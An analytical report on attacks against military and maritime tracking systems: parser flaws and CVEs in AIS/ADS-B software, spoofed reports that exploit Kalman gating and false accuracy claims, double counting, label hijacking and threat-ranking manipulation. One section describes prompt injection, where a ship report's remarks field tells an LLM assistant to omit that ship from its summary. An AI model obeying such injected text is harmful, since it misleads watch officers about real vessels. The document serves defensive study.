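Log4j2 is a widely used library with which Java programs log their activity. Because of a flaw disclosed in December 2021, certain text in a log entry could make the library contact a computer of the attacker's choice and run code from it. A tracking program that merely logged the ship names it received might therefore be vulnerable. In *On Apache Log4j2 Exploitation in Aeronautical, Maritime, and Aerospace Communication*, Juvonen, Costin and colleagues (2022) describe sending such text by radio in a laboratory. They ran code on the receiving computer through AIS, ADS-B and ACARS, a text messaging system between aircraft and the ground.

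Juvonen and colleagues conclude that unsophisticated attackers could do the same. That is fair with regard to equipment and skill, but finding a suitable target would be harder. A related master's thesis, *Apache Log4j2 exploitation in aeronautical, maritime, and aerospace communication*, explains that the attacks work when known preconditions hold and that the tests used intentionally vulnerable software. A real receiver would have to run an unpatched version of the library and log the field containing the text. For the attacker to run code in the usual way, the receiver would also have to connect to the attacker's computer, which a closed military network should prevent.

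Crashing a receiver is much easier. *Towards a Unified Cybersecurity Testing Lab for Satellite, Aerospace, Avionics, Maritime, Drone* (Costin, Turtiainen and colleagues, 2023) describes tests at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland on portable cockpit receivers paired with pilots' tablet apps. An attack meant to disable the equipment affected about 63 per cent of 44 set-ups that used the main ADS-B frequency, 37 per cent of 24 that used a second one, and 89 per cent of 19 AIS set-ups.

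Those percentages don't show how many failures came from a parsing mistake, since a flood of valid messages can also overwhelm a receiver. The laboratory's work on a small satellite device is clearer evidence of such mistakes. Costin and colleagues fuzzed the device, sending it large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs to see which ones made it fail. Particular packets consistently disabled its communications until someone hard-reset it. The cockpit equipment was mostly for light aircraft, so neither result is strong evidence about a warship's receivers.

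### Published flaws in tracking software

Recent advisories describe the same mistakes in ship-tracking software. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66216* (2025) describes an overflow in AIS-catcher, an AIS receiver program, that is similar to the example above and could let an attacker write about a kilobyte of data into a 128-byte space. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66216* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. An assessment attached to the MITRE entry records a proof of concept, meaning that someone had shown how to exploit the flaw, though not necessarily in a real attack.

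MITRE's *CVE-2025-66217* (2025) describes a flaw in another part of AIS-catcher, which receives messages from an internet service. A message with a false length could crash the program immediately. If a developer had built AIS-catcher into a larger system, the flaw might also let an attacker run code. Version 0.64 fixed both flaws for users who install it.

A flaw in libais, a library that other programs use to decode AIS, became public in June 2026. According to *CVE-2026-56770 Detail* in the U.S. National Vulnerability Database, the library used an identifier as a position in a list without checking that the position existed. An attacker could crash a service or a vessel's system by sending a crafted message over marine radio or through an internet feed. VulnCheck's *libais 0.15* credits the security company FuzzingLabs with the discovery and scores the flaw as a threat to availability,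 with no direct effect on confidentiality or integrity.

Finding every affected copy of a library like this is difficult. The advisory's title refers to version 0.15, but Debian's *CVE-2026-56770* lists packages numbered 0.17 as vulnerable. An administrator who compared only version numbers might wrongly conclude a system was safe. Developers also copy libraries into their own products, sometimes without telling the customer which ones they used.

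Several flaws published in September 2026 affect MOOS-IvP, a framework for robot boats and underwater vehicles. They are relevant here because the vehicles exchange node reports, which give each vehicle's name and position much as a track does. OSV's *CVE-2026-85449* (2026) describes how an attacker could keep sending reports with new vehicle names until the operator's display ran out of memory and stalled, even if each report was well formed. VulnCheck's *MOOS-IvP through 24.8.1 out of bounds read in isBraced isQuoted and isChevroned* describes a flaw in which extra spaces around a report's text were enough to make the software read past the end of it.

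The most serious vulnerability in the group, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-85437* (2026), let false length fields overflow memory and possibly run code, including when someone opened a recorded log file. The log-file route would matter to any organisation that replays old missions for training or investigation. But Halo Security's *MOOS-IvP Buffer Overflow in String Decoders* notes that people mostly use the framework in closed research or operational settings, so attackers could rarely reach it over the internet.

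The published examples closest to military software involve the Team Awareness Kit (TAK), a family of apps that soldiers and emergency crews use to share their positions on a map. OSV's *CVE-2022-25507* (2022) describes a cross-site scripting flaw in the web interface of FreeTAKServer, an open-source server for these apps. An attacker could store code in the callsign field, and it would run in the browser of anyone who viewed the page. The attacker needed an account, and the flaw received a medium severity rating.

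A similar flaw in Malla, a dashboard for hobbyist radio networks, needed even less access. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-43980* reports that any participant in a public network could choose a name that ran code in the browser of every visitor to the dashboard. A common picture is also a shared display, so a malicious name in it could reach many people in the same way.

Two other flaws in team-awareness software don't belong in this category. GCVE's *CVE-2024-41722* (2024) describes a flaw in goTenna's radio plugin for TAK that could let an attacker insert messages under any callsign if the network was unencrypted or the attacker had already broken its encryption. This is spoofing because the messages don't make the software misbehave. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55177* (2026) describes a flaw in CloudTAK, a web server that a logged-in user could make fetch addresses inside its own network. That flaw is in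 a web request and doesn't involve track records.

None of these advisories or experiments documents a record carrying malicious code into a military fusion system, and there appears to be no public account of such a case. In 2018 CSIAC noted a "lack of openly documented cyber-attacks" against U.S. Defense Department platforms of any kind. That statement is old, and a military that discovered such an attack would have good reasons to keep it secret. The shortage of published flaws in military track processors is also weak evidence that they are safe, because outside researchers usually can't obtain the software to test it. The public evidence shows only that programs that do the same job have repeatedly contained these flaws, and that some of the flaws could be exploited by radio in a laboratory.

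### Making the reader of the record safer

The most direct defence is a strict grammar that defines everything a valid record may contain. The parser rejects any record that breaks these rules before any other software processes it. For example, a latitude must lie between −90 and 90 degrees, a name must use only permitted characters, and the stated length must match the number of bytes received. CSIAC proposes similar checks for the networks inside military vehicles and aircraft, including whether each message has a valid address, arrives on schedule and contains values that change at a believable rate.

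A parser that rejects every irregular report may remove a real ship from the picture, because equipment from different manufacturers doesn't always follow a standard exactly. Engineers can reduce this problem by setting the rejected record aside and telling the operator that the system received a report it couldn't read. They then have to make sure that the tool for examining rejected records is also safe.

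A further step is to rebuild each record. Software extracts the validated position, speed and identity, discards the original, and writes a new record from those values alone. This removes anything hidden in unused space or an odd encoding. But rebuilding also breaks any digital signature on the original, because the signature covers the exact bytes the sender signed. The next system then has to rely on the rebuilding software to identify the data's source, which makes that software an attractive target.

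Memory-safe programming languages prevent overflows by checking each memory access. If a program handling a message tries to write a thousandth byte into a 128-byte space, it stops or reports an error. This greatly reduces the risk that an attacker will take control by corrupting memory, but the program may still crash. Memory safety also doesn't prevent command injection. Log4j2 was written in Java, a memory-safe language, yet it ran the attacker's code without any memory error, because its designers had given it a lookup feature.

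Isolation limits the damage when a parser fails. Engineers can run the parser as a separate program that has no network connection, can't read other files and can pass on only a simple record of fixed size. An attacker who takes it over controls very little, but can still use it to produce false tracks. A record that crashes the parser every time it is read can also leave the operator without that source, and restarting the parser automatically won't help if the record is still at the front of the queue.

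Military networks often have another barrier because they separate information by classification. AIS and ADS-B reports come from unclassified sources, so they must cross into a classified network before appearing on a secret common picture. A filter at the boundary, called a guard, checks each record against rules and may rebuild it. Some boundaries also use a data diode, a device that physically limits data to one direction.

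A diode would block the usual Log4j attack because the affected computer couldn't contact the attacker to collect the code. It would also stop a compromised computer from sending secrets back through the diode. But it would not stop a record that contained everything needed to crash the program on the other side. A guard that inspects the record's contents could stop it, but the guard needs its own parser, which may have flaws. Both devices would also let through a correctly formatted report of a ship that doesn't exist.

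Testing can find many parser flaws before an attacker does, but the results depend on the method. Havermans, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing Space Communication Protocols*, tested five open-source programs that handle space communications. They combined fuzzing that builds messages from a protocol's rules with fuzzing that tracks which parts of the program each input reaches. *Systematically detecting packet validation vulnerabilities embedded network stacks* argues for starting with a more systematic method, which tries up to three changes per packet in every state of the protocol. On four programs that handle network traffic in small devices, this method reproduced 12 of 14 known flaws and found seven new defects. Three of the four programs had defects that earlier fuzzing had missed. However, the method can't reveal a failure that requires more than three changes to a packet.

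### Text that a language model follows

A newer form of the attack doesn't need a parser flaw. Suppose a watch officer uses an assistant based on a large language model to summarise several hundred ship reports. The remarks field of one report includes a sentence in ordinary English telling the assistant to leave that ship out. The parser reads the remarks correctly and the database stores them safely, but the assistant may follow the instruction and produce a fluent summary that omits the ship.

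Researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it processes as one sequence of text. Developers can label the material as data and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but training only makes the model more likely to ignore them. It doesn't create the fixed boundary that a well-designed database keeps between a command and the values it uses. Checking the record against a strict grammar doesn't help much either, because the malicious sentence may contain only permitted characters.

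Short fields make the attack harder. AIS allows 20 characters for a ship's name, which leaves little room for an instruction, although an attacker could spread a sentence over several names if the assistant reads them together. Remarks, safety messages and intelligence reports allow much longer text. An assistant that only writes summaries can mislead a person, but one that can change a track's identity or send messages could act on the false instruction before anyone noticed.

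Published tests suggest that a persistent attacker often succeeds, even though most single attempts fail. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to attack 22 AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. Participants made 1.8 million attempts at prompt injection, and more than 60,000 of them, about one in 30, led an agent to break its rules. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have roughly even odds of succeeding within 20 tries. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts differ in skill and attackers learn from failures, but a transmitter can easily repeat a message 20 times.

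In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most of the defences' designers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Both studies tested general-purpose models and agents, not an assistant reading military tracks, and newer models may resist better, so the percentages can't be applied directly to a command centre.

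The more dependable approach is to limit what a successful injection can do. A model that reads free text can run without any tools and return only a choice from a fixed list, such as "routine", "distress" or "needs review". Separate software, which never receives the original text, then determines what to do with that choice. With this design, an instruction in the remarks field cannot make the system send a message or delete a track. It can still cause the wrong choice, so a ship that asked for help might appear as routine. The operator's display should therefore take its list of ships directly from the track database, so that every ship appears even if the assistant's summary omits it.

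## How a spoofed report passes association and fusion

Once a spoofed report has passed the format checks, the tracking software compares it with the predicted position, assigns it to a track, and weights it. Engineers designed these steps to handle random sensor errors, so the steps offer much less protection against errors that an attacker chooses.

### Prediction, innovation and the association gate

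Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls a workhorse for sensor fusion. The filter repeats two steps. In the prediction step, it uses its last estimate to predict where the target is now. An aircraft 10,000 metres from a radar and approaching at 200 metres per second should be 9,600 metres away two seconds later. The filter also increases its uncertainty, because the pilot may have turned or changed speed. In the update step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a new measurement. The more precise the measurement is relative to the prediction, the closer the estimate moves to it.

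The innovation is the measurement minus the prediction. If the radar measures 9,650 metres, the innovation is 50 metres. Before using the measurement, the tracker checks whether a difference of that size is plausible by calculating:

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

ν (the Greek letter nu) is the innovation, a column with one number for each quantity the sensor measures, such as range and bearing. S is the innovation covariance, a table showing how much the innovation should vary if the measurement came from the tracked object. It combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the measurement. Multiplying by S⁻¹, the inverse of S, is the matrix version of dividing by S. The raised T turns the column into a row, so the multiplication produces a single number, d².

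With only one measured quantity, the formula becomes d² = ν²/S, which is the square of the innovation measured in standard deviations. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 40 metres and the radar has one of 30 metres, S is 40² + 30², or 2,500, and an innovation of 50 metres gives a d² of 1.

If the filter's assumptions are right, d² follows the chi-square distribution, from which engineers choose a limit called the association gate. For one measured quantity, 99 per cent of genuine measurements have a d² below 6.63. For two quantities, the figure is 9.21. The gate mainly reduces the number of possible matches, and Gammelli and colleagues note that in dense traffic it can cut the candidates for a track from dozens to a handful.

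The formula uses only the measurement, the prediction and the uncertainty attached to each, not the aircraft's true position. A false measurement near the prediction therefore passes, while a true measurement of an aircraft that has just turned sharply may fail. Passing the gate is useful evidence that a report is real only if false reports are unlikely to fall near the prediction. An attacker who can see the real aircraft, or read the network's tracks, can place a false report there.

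### Staying inside the gate

Designers can't just narrow the gate to keep false reports out, because it could also reject genuine reports when an aircraft manoeuvres. *False data injection in Kalman Filters in an aerospace setting* (Roeling, 2016) tested a filter on the recorded ADS-B positions of an airliner flying from Antalya to Amsterdam, with artificial noise added. Even without an attack, the filter's errors exceeded their expected bounds during sudden manoeuvres and took 20 to 50 seconds to settle. Roeling then supplied false measurements that always stayed within the allowed limit. They pulled the estimate away from the flight path, but did not make it diverge completely.

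Roeling concludes that the limit kept the damage bounded, but acknowledges that earlier research had destabilised a filter despite its failure detectors. The artificial noise may also have made the limit too loose. In general, a gate restricts how far one report can pull a track, but not how far a long series can, because each accepted report also moves the next prediction. For example, a simple tracker might estimate only position and move 30 per cent of the way towards each measurement. If every false measurement is 100 metres ahead of the prediction, the track moves 30 metres per scan. After ten scans it is 300 metres out of place, although no innovation exceeded 100 metres. Genuine measurements from another sensor would limit this drift if the tracker still accepted them.

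Kersten (2022), in *False Data Injection of a Robotic Navigation System*, studied a simulated two-wheeled robot that navigated by lidar. Its filter and fault detector easily caught sudden, severe changes but mostly missed false data that grew slowly and stayed about as large as the normal noise. Similarly, in the simulated radar network described earlier, small distortions did more damage to the real track than large ones.

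Roeling and Kersten both give the attacker large advantages. Roeling's attacker knows the incoming data, the filter and the exact limit, and Roeling questions how realistic that is. An attacker who knew less would have to make smaller changes or accept that the tracker would reject some.

The gate also widens when the sensors stop detecting an object. The tracker usually keeps the track for a while by predicting the object's motion, which engineers call coasting. As *The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups* (2021) notes, the size of the gate depends on the track's error covariance, so it grows as the track becomes less certain. Suppose an aircraft's track has a standard deviation of 50 metres in position and 10 metres per second in speed. For a sensor accurate to 20 metres, the 99 per cent gate extends about 140 metres either side of the prediction. After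 ten seconds of coasting it extends about 290 metres, and after 30 seconds about 785. The gate has to widen because the aircraft could be anywhere in that area, but this makes a track easiest to mislead just after jamming or terrain has interrupted the real measurements.

Several measurements may fall inside one gate. The simplest trackers choose the pairings with the lowest total score, often the sum of their d² values, so a false measurement can displace a true one by being closer to the prediction. Other methods combine the candidates, weighted by probability, or keep several possible histories until later data distinguishes them. These methods reduce the damage from a single wrong choice, but they still calculate the probabilities from the prediction and the stated uncertainties, both of which a dishonest source can influence.

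*A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) points out a further weakness of using d² to choose between candidates. An imprecise measurement can score better than a precise one that is closer to the track. For a prediction with a standard deviation of 50 metres, a measurement 60 metres away and accurate to 10 metres has a d² of about 1.4, while one 100 metres away and accurate to only 100 metres has a d² of 0.8. A likelihood score corrects this by penalising imprecision. It works well when sensors report their accuracy correctly, but it favours a source that overstates its accuracy.

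The rule that confirms a new track only after several detections works much better against clutter than against an attacker. Suppose it requires three detections in five scans. If clutter falls inside the gate in one scan out of 20, it has about a one in 860 chance of meeting the rule, but a transmitter that supplies a consistent false measurement on every scan will always meet it.

Records of accepted measurements can also make a tracker appear to work better than it does. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) explains that innovations that pass a gate do not follow the chi-square pattern, even if every assumption of the filter is correct, because the gate has removed the largest ones. With one measured quantity, the average d² should be 1, but it falls to about 0.92 after a 99 per cent gate and about 0.76 after a 95 per cent gate. Tests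 that look for a suspicious pattern over many scans have to allow for this.

### How a false claim of accuracy gains weight

Once a report is inside the gate, its influence depends on its stated accuracy. The standard method gives each report a weight equal to one divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, so a sensor with half the error of another gets four times the weight. This is the best way to combine independent reports whose errors are random and whose stated accuracies are correct.

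Suppose an object is at 0 metres on a line. An honest source reports 0 metres with a standard deviation of 100 metres. A dishonest source reports 250 metres and claims a standard deviation of 20 metres. The variance of the difference between them should be 100² + 20², or 10,400. So:

d² = 250² / 10,400 ≈ 6.0

This is below the limit of 6.63, so the system accepts that the two reports could describe the same object. It then fuses them:

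fused position = (0/100² + 250/20²) / (1/100² + 1/20²) ≈ 240 metres

The spoofed report receives about 96 per cent of the weight. The fused standard deviation is 19.6 metres, so the display would show a position as accurate to about 20 metres when it is wrong by 240. In this method, the fused uncertainty depends only on the sources' stated accuracies, not on how far apart their reports are, so it would be the same if both had reported 0 metres.

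The effect of the claim is clear if the false position stays at 250 metres and only the claimed accuracy changes.

| Claimed standard deviation | d² | Fused position | Fused standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3.1 | 125 m | 71 m |
| 50 m | 5.0 | 200 m | 45 m |
| 20 m | 6.0 | 240 m | 20 m |
| 5 m | 6.2 | 249 m | 5 m |

A more precise claim makes the gate slightly harder to pass, but d² cannot exceed 250²/100², or 6.25, because the calculation always includes the honest source's own variance of 10,000. The weakness comes largely from the honest source's poor accuracy. If that source were accurate to 10 metres, a report with a claimed accuracy of 20 metres could be at most about 58 metres away and still pass, and would move the fused position by only about 12 metres.

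The first false report also reduces the effect of the next honest one. If the object is stationary and the honest source reports 0 metres again, the report passes the gate but moves the track only from 240 metres to about 231. A real tracker adds some uncertainty at each prediction, so honest data would have a little more influence. If a better honest sensor, accurate to 20 metres, instead reports 0 metres while the track is at 240, the report's d² is about 74, far above the limit. The tracker then rejects its most accurate measurement or uses it to start a second track.

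Features that help with ordinary faults may make this worse. Gammelli and colleagues describe filters that reduce a sensor's weight when its innovations are persistently large, and others that estimate a sensor's constant error and subtract it. These help when heavy rain degrades a camera or a radar slips out of alignment. But if a source of false reports already dominates the track, the accurate radar will have the large innovations. The system might then give the radar less weight, or subtract a nonexistent 240-metre error from its measurements.

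*SoK* (2025), a review of physical attacks on sensors, cites a few studies in which deceiving one sensor was enough to deceive the whole system because the fusion algorithm relied mainly on that sensor, as the self-driving cars described earlier relied on lidar. A well-designed system relies most on its most accurate source, so it can be most vulnerable to an attack on that source.

Receivers need stated accuracy to tell a precise radar from a crude one, but they can set a minimum uncertainty for each type of source. With a minimum of 100 metres, the false report in the example would move the fused position to 125 metres instead of 240. This nearly halves the error but loses some accuracy when the report is genuine. Receivers can also weight each source by how trustworthy it has proved. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) tests such weights in simulation. Under ordinary fusion,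 without those weights, false tracks from two compromised sources raised the error score from about 1.2 to over 7.

Networks delay some reports, so a good tracker applies each one at its stated time of measurement, not its time of arrival. For an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, a one-second error in the stated time has the same effect as a 250-metre error in position.

### Fusing tracks, and counting one report several times

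The example treats two sources as independent, but they often are not when units exchange finished tracks. In this arrangement, called track-to-track fusion, the receiver gets each unit's estimate and covariance but not the original measurements, so it may be unable to tell whether two tracks are based on the same measurements.

*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) gives three reasons why two tracks may share errors. Their sensors may interfere with each other, the units may have exchanged information earlier, or the object may move in a way that neither filter predicted, such as turning suddenly, which makes both predictions wrong in the same direction. Because of this last effect, even two separately operated radars are less independent than they appear.

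Earlier exchanges of information cause double counting, where a system treats one piece of evidence as several. Suppose a command centre has two independent reports that an object is at 0 metres, each with a standard deviation of 100 metres. A third, false report puts the object at 250 metres with the same stated standard deviation. Fusing the three gives a position of about 83 metres, which is wrong but reflects the balance of evidence. If the false report instead reaches the centre directly, through a ship and through an aircraft, and the centre treats the copies as independent, it counts three reports of the false position and two of the true one. The fused position becomes 150 metres, and its stated standard deviation falls from 58 metres to 45.

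Each copy also makes the next one easier to accept. The first has a d² of about 4.2 against the two honest reports. It pulls the track towards 250 metres, so the second copy has a d² of 2.1, and the third 1.25. An operator might take the growing agreement as confirmation, even though all three units passed on the same message.

This can happen without an attacker. Suppose two ships, each with a radar accurate to 100 metres, exchange tracks of a stationary object. Their combined measurements justify a standard deviation of 71 metres. But if the ships take turns fusing the other's latest track into their own and sending back the result, the stated figure falls to 28 metres after five fusions, with no new measurements. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call this "data incest" in *Decentralized Data Fusion*, and describe keeping track of the shared information as cumbersome or even impossible.

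An overconfident tracker gives new measurements too little weight. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby simulated a car and a truck that tracked a van approaching a junction and shared their estimates. The car fused the tracks as if they were independent, which made it overconfident, and its estimated path overshot when the van turned. This was one simulated example, although the researchers describe the result as typical. In a system with a narrow gate, the same overconfidence could make the tracker reject the measurements that would have corrected its estimate.

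One way to limit double counting is for each unit to send only the information it has gained since a starting estimate, which all units must share. Gammelli and colleagues show that adding up these increments can give exactly the same result as sending every measurement to one centre. Link 16 uses a simpler approach, in which normally only one unit at a time is responsible for reporting an object to the network, and this avoids many duplicates. The choice of reporting unit is therefore important, and it is based on a track quality score that the reporting unit calculates itself.

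### Covariance intersection

When the shared information is unknown, engineers often use covariance intersection. It combines two estimates, x₁ and x₂, with covariances P₁ and P₂, as follows:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

P⁻¹x = ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂

Here x is the fused estimate and P is its covariance. The inverse of a covariance measures how much information an estimate contains. Ordinary fusion adds the information from both sources in full. Covariance intersection multiplies one source's information by ω (omega), which is between 0 and 1, and the other's by 1 − ω. Because these weights add up to one, the method can't double-count information that both estimates contain. The software usually chooses the ω that minimizes the fused uncertainty.

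Covariance intersection works best when the sources have different strengths. Suppose one radar is accurate to 100 metres east–west and 300 metres north–south, and another to 300 metres east–west and 100 metres north–south. It gives a fused standard deviation of 134 metres in both directions. Ordinary fusion would give 95 metres, which is correct only if the radars' errors are independent. If both estimates have the same covariance, covariance intersection gives no improvement, because one estimate might be a copy of the other.

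Covariance intersection is attractive because, as Forsling, Noack and Hendeby explain, the fused covariance will not understate the real uncertainty, regardless of how the errors of the two estimates are related, as long as neither input understates its own. A dishonest source breaks this condition by understating its uncertainty. In the one-dimensional example, covariance intersection minimises the fused uncertainty by using only the source with the smaller claimed variance. It would therefore put the object at 250 metres, slightly further from the truth than the 240 metres that ordinary fusion gives.

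Covariance intersection handles repeated reports better because it removes the false confidence they create, but it can't identify the false position. If the command centre used it on the three copies of the false report and the two honest reports, weighting all five equally, the fused position would still be 150 metres. The stated standard deviation would be 100 metres instead of 45, so the track would remain open to correction.

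Systems that use covariance intersection also tend to gate incoming estimates before fusing them. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), drones exchange estimates of an object's position, and each drone checks that an incoming estimate matches one of its own tracks before applying covariance intersection. This design is reasonable when bandwidth is limited and every drone sends reliable estimates. If a drone sends false ones, the gate still tests only whether they are close enough to an existing track, and covariance intersection then accepts the accuracy that the sender claims.

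### Label hijacking

In their March 2026 paper, Calatrava and colleagues call the theft of a track's label "label hijacking." In the networks they studied, the software matches tracks within a set distance of each other and gives each fused pair the label of the longer-lived track.

The attack transfers the label of one real object, the victim, to another, the impostor. It has three stages:

1. **Mimicry.** The attacker sends a spoofed track that follows the victim closely. The software matches the two, so the spoofed track shares the victim's label.
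2. **Extraction.** The victim enters a blind region, where no honest node can see it. The spoofed track is now the only one with that label and can move away. When the victim reappears somewhere else, the software treats it as a new object and gives it a new label.
3. **Injection.** The spoofed track meets the impostor's track. The software matches them and passes the older label to the impostor. The attacker can then stop transmitting.

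Calatrava and colleagues compare the extraction stage to an old form of radar deception, in which a jammer imitates an aircraft's echo, then gradually moves the false echo away, and the radar's gate follows it. In the extraction stage, the attacker draws away an identity rather than a position.

The result could be serious if operators attach important information to the label. Suppose the victim is a friendly transport aircraft that the crew identified an hour ago, and the impostor is an enemy drone. The drone may appear as friendly, and the transport aircraft may reappear as "unknown", the tag that the two American jets carried when the Gettysburg fired on them.

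The simulation used three sensors in a line, at 0, 1,000 and 1,800 metres, each with a range of 800 metres and a limited field of view. They tracked two real objects for 80 time steps. Each sensor detected an object in view 98 per cent of the time, with measurement noise of only 2 metres. The attacker controlled the middle sensor's communication channel, and the researchers examined the fused picture at the third sensor. That sensor gave equal weight to the tracks it fused, so the attacker didn't need to claim unusual accuracy.

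The researchers tried two versions. In the abrupt version, the attacker stopped transmitting while the victim was out of sight, then reappeared next to the impostor. No real object could have made that jump, but the label still moved to the impostor because the framework compared only the distance between tracks and did not check whether their motion was physically possible. The stealthy version, in which the spoofed track moved smoothly from one object to the other, also succeeded. That track could accelerate at about three times gravity, which might be possible for an agile drone but not for a ship, so a motion check that accounted for the type of object might still catch it.

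The distance test was also very permissive. It averages the distance between two tracks over a period, but counts any distance above the cut-off as equal to the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 50 metres and two tracks are far apart in nine scans out of ten, but 40 metres apart in the other. The average is 49 metres, so that one close scan is enough for the software to treat them as the same object. Requiring the tracks to be close in most scans would make hijacking harder, but could delay the matching of real tracks when sensors see an object only briefly.

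Calatrava and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times, and tracking accuracy fell clearly in both versions of the attack. The abrupt version also made the system briefly undercount the objects, and the stealthy version made it overcount them. The paper reports the hijacking itself only in a single representative run and gives no success rate, so the experiment shows that the attack can work against this research framework, but not how reliably.

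### How far the assumptions hold in military networks

Label hijacking depends on four assumptions. One is that the sensors have limited views that overlap only partly, so that the victim can disappear. This is realistic. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect an aircraft flying at 100 metres only out to about 60 kilometres, because of the Earth's curvature, and mountains can hide aircraft at much shorter distances. Airborne radar fills many of these gaps, but there are seldom enough radar aircraft to cover every area all the time.

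The attacker must also control a direct neighbour of each node it wants to deceive or whose tracks it wants to read. This is probably the greatest obstacle. On an encrypted military link, the attacker would need a compromised terminal or component, or an insider. But many tactical links broadcast to all members, so one compromised terminal might have far more neighbours than the middle sensor in the simulation.

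The assumption noted earlier, that a node can't check whether a sender could have seen the object it reports, fits military networks least well. A Link 16 receiver could use the positions that members broadcast, along with each unit's radar range and height, to question a ship's claim to have detected a low-flying aircraft 200 kilometres away. But units also forward tracks from other sensors, so a report from outside a ship's own coverage may be genuine. The check would need reliable provenance data to tell forwarded tracks from spoofed ones, and there appears to be no public account of how thoroughly fielded systems carry it out.

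Finally, the attacker must know when the victim enters and leaves a blind region. It can infer this from the tracks it intercepts, since updates stop when a node loses sight of an object. Calatrava and colleagues assume that the delay between the victim crossing the boundary and the tracks showing it is negligible. In practice, a tracker may coast before dropping a track, and may need several detections to confirm it again. If the attacker moved the spoofed track too early, an honest node would still be reporting the victim on its original course, which could expose the spoofed track.

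Other research frameworks do check incoming data. In *Resilient Consensus-Based Target Tracking under False Data Injection Attacks in Multi-Agent Networks* (Ghods and Doostmohammadian, 2025), each node compares its measurement with its own prediction and discards the measurement if the difference (the innovation) is too large. When an attack affected half the nodes in a simulation, this reduced the average squared error by about 65 per cent compared with the researchers' earlier method. A similar test on incoming tracks would probably stop the abrupt version of label hijacking. It would be less useful against the stealthy version, since Ghods and Doostmohammadian designed their check for attacks that cause sharp changes. Their threshold also rises when the nodes disagree more, so an attacker who first created disagreement might get larger false measurements past the check.

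Unlike the simulated network, military crews can also check a track's identity by sending another IFF challenge, comparing the track with a flight plan or asking a pilot to look. In the earlier example, the drone should give no friendly reply to a new challenge, while the returning transport aircraft should answer correctly. This protects the crew only if someone repeats the challenge after a track has been out of sight, instead of relying on its existing label.

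## How automated prioritisation carries a false track upward

A crew can repeat an IFF challenge only for tracks it has time to examine, and a busy display may hold hundreds. Threat evaluation software influences which tracks the crew looks at first by scoring each one on its fused position, speed and identity. A spoofed track can outrank every real one because the attacker can choose values that produce a high score.

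### How software scores a threat

Identity is usually one of the most important inputs to the priority ranking. Others include speed, altitude, whether an aircraft is following a recognised air route, and what signals it is transmitting. Software also estimates where the object is going and calculates its closest point of approach, which is the shortest distance at which it would pass the ship if neither changed course or speed. The time to that point shows how long the crew has to react.

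If r is the object's position relative to the ship and v is its velocity relative to the ship, the time t and distance d of closest approach are:

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

d = |r + vt|

Suppose an aircraft is 60 kilometres east and 5 kilometres north of a stationary ship, flying due west at 250 metres per second. It will pass 5 kilometres north of the ship in four minutes. At that range, an error of five degrees in its estimated heading can make it appear to be flying almost straight at the ship.

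Some systems apply fixed rules to these inputs, and others add up weighted scores or calculate probabilities. Militaries rarely publish the details, but an invented formula shows how a weighted score works:

score = 0.4 × H + 0.3 × (1 − d/50) + 0.3 × (1 − t/20)

H is 1 for a hostile track and 0 for a friendly one, d is in kilometres, and t is in minutes. An object that will pass more than 50 kilometres away scores zero for distance, and one more than 20 minutes away scores zero for time.

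A friendly aircraft that will pass at 10 kilometres in 10 minutes scores 0 + 0.24 + 0.15, or 0.39. A spoofed track labelled hostile and following the same path as the aircraft in the earlier example scores 0.4 + 0.27 + 0.24, or 0.91. The spoofed track goes to the top of the list even though there is no real object at its position.

An attacker could also change the order without adding a track. If label hijacking gave the friendly aircraft a hostile identity, its score would rise from 0.39 to 0.79. If a real hostile drone on the 5-kilometre path acquired a friendly label, its score would fall from 0.91 to 0.51, and it might drop below much less important tracks.

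### What a ranked list leaves out

A tracker normally stores an uncertainty for each position, and an identification process may assign only a 55 per cent probability that an aircraft is hostile. In the formula above, H has to be 0 or 1, so the software discards that uncertainty. A commander who sees "hostile, 0.91" can't tell whether the identity came from three sensors or from one missing IFF reply.

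The software could set H to the probability itself, 0.55. The track on the 5-kilometre path would then score 0.73, the same as an aircraft that is certainly hostile and will pass at 20 kilometres in 10 minutes. But the crew should try to identify the first aircraft immediately and prepare to defend against the second.

Ranking also tends to bring errors to the top, even without an attacker. Suppose 200 harmless aircraft should each score 0.4, but their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The track with the largest upward error will top the list, with a score of about 0.67 on average. An officer who examines only the top few tracks will therefore find more errors than the system's average accuracy would suggest.

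Multiplying each score by the probability that the track is real would reverse the order if that probability were 0.95 for the friendly aircraft and 0.1 for the spoofed track. However, a real missile that only one sensor has detected may also start with a probability of 0.1, so its score would fall by the same factor as the spoofed track's.

| Track | Score if real | Estimated probability that it is real | Score × probability |
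|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Spoofed hostile track | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Real surprise attack, seen by one sensor | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

When the multiplication moves a spoofed track down the list, it also hides evidence of the attack. It may also fail to move the track down, because trackers often estimate this probability from how regularly the detections arrive and how well they fit a path. An attacker can control both. If the software gives the spoofed track a probability of 0.95, its final score is 0.86 and it returns to the top. The estimate helps against deception only if it accounts for whether independent sensors support the track.

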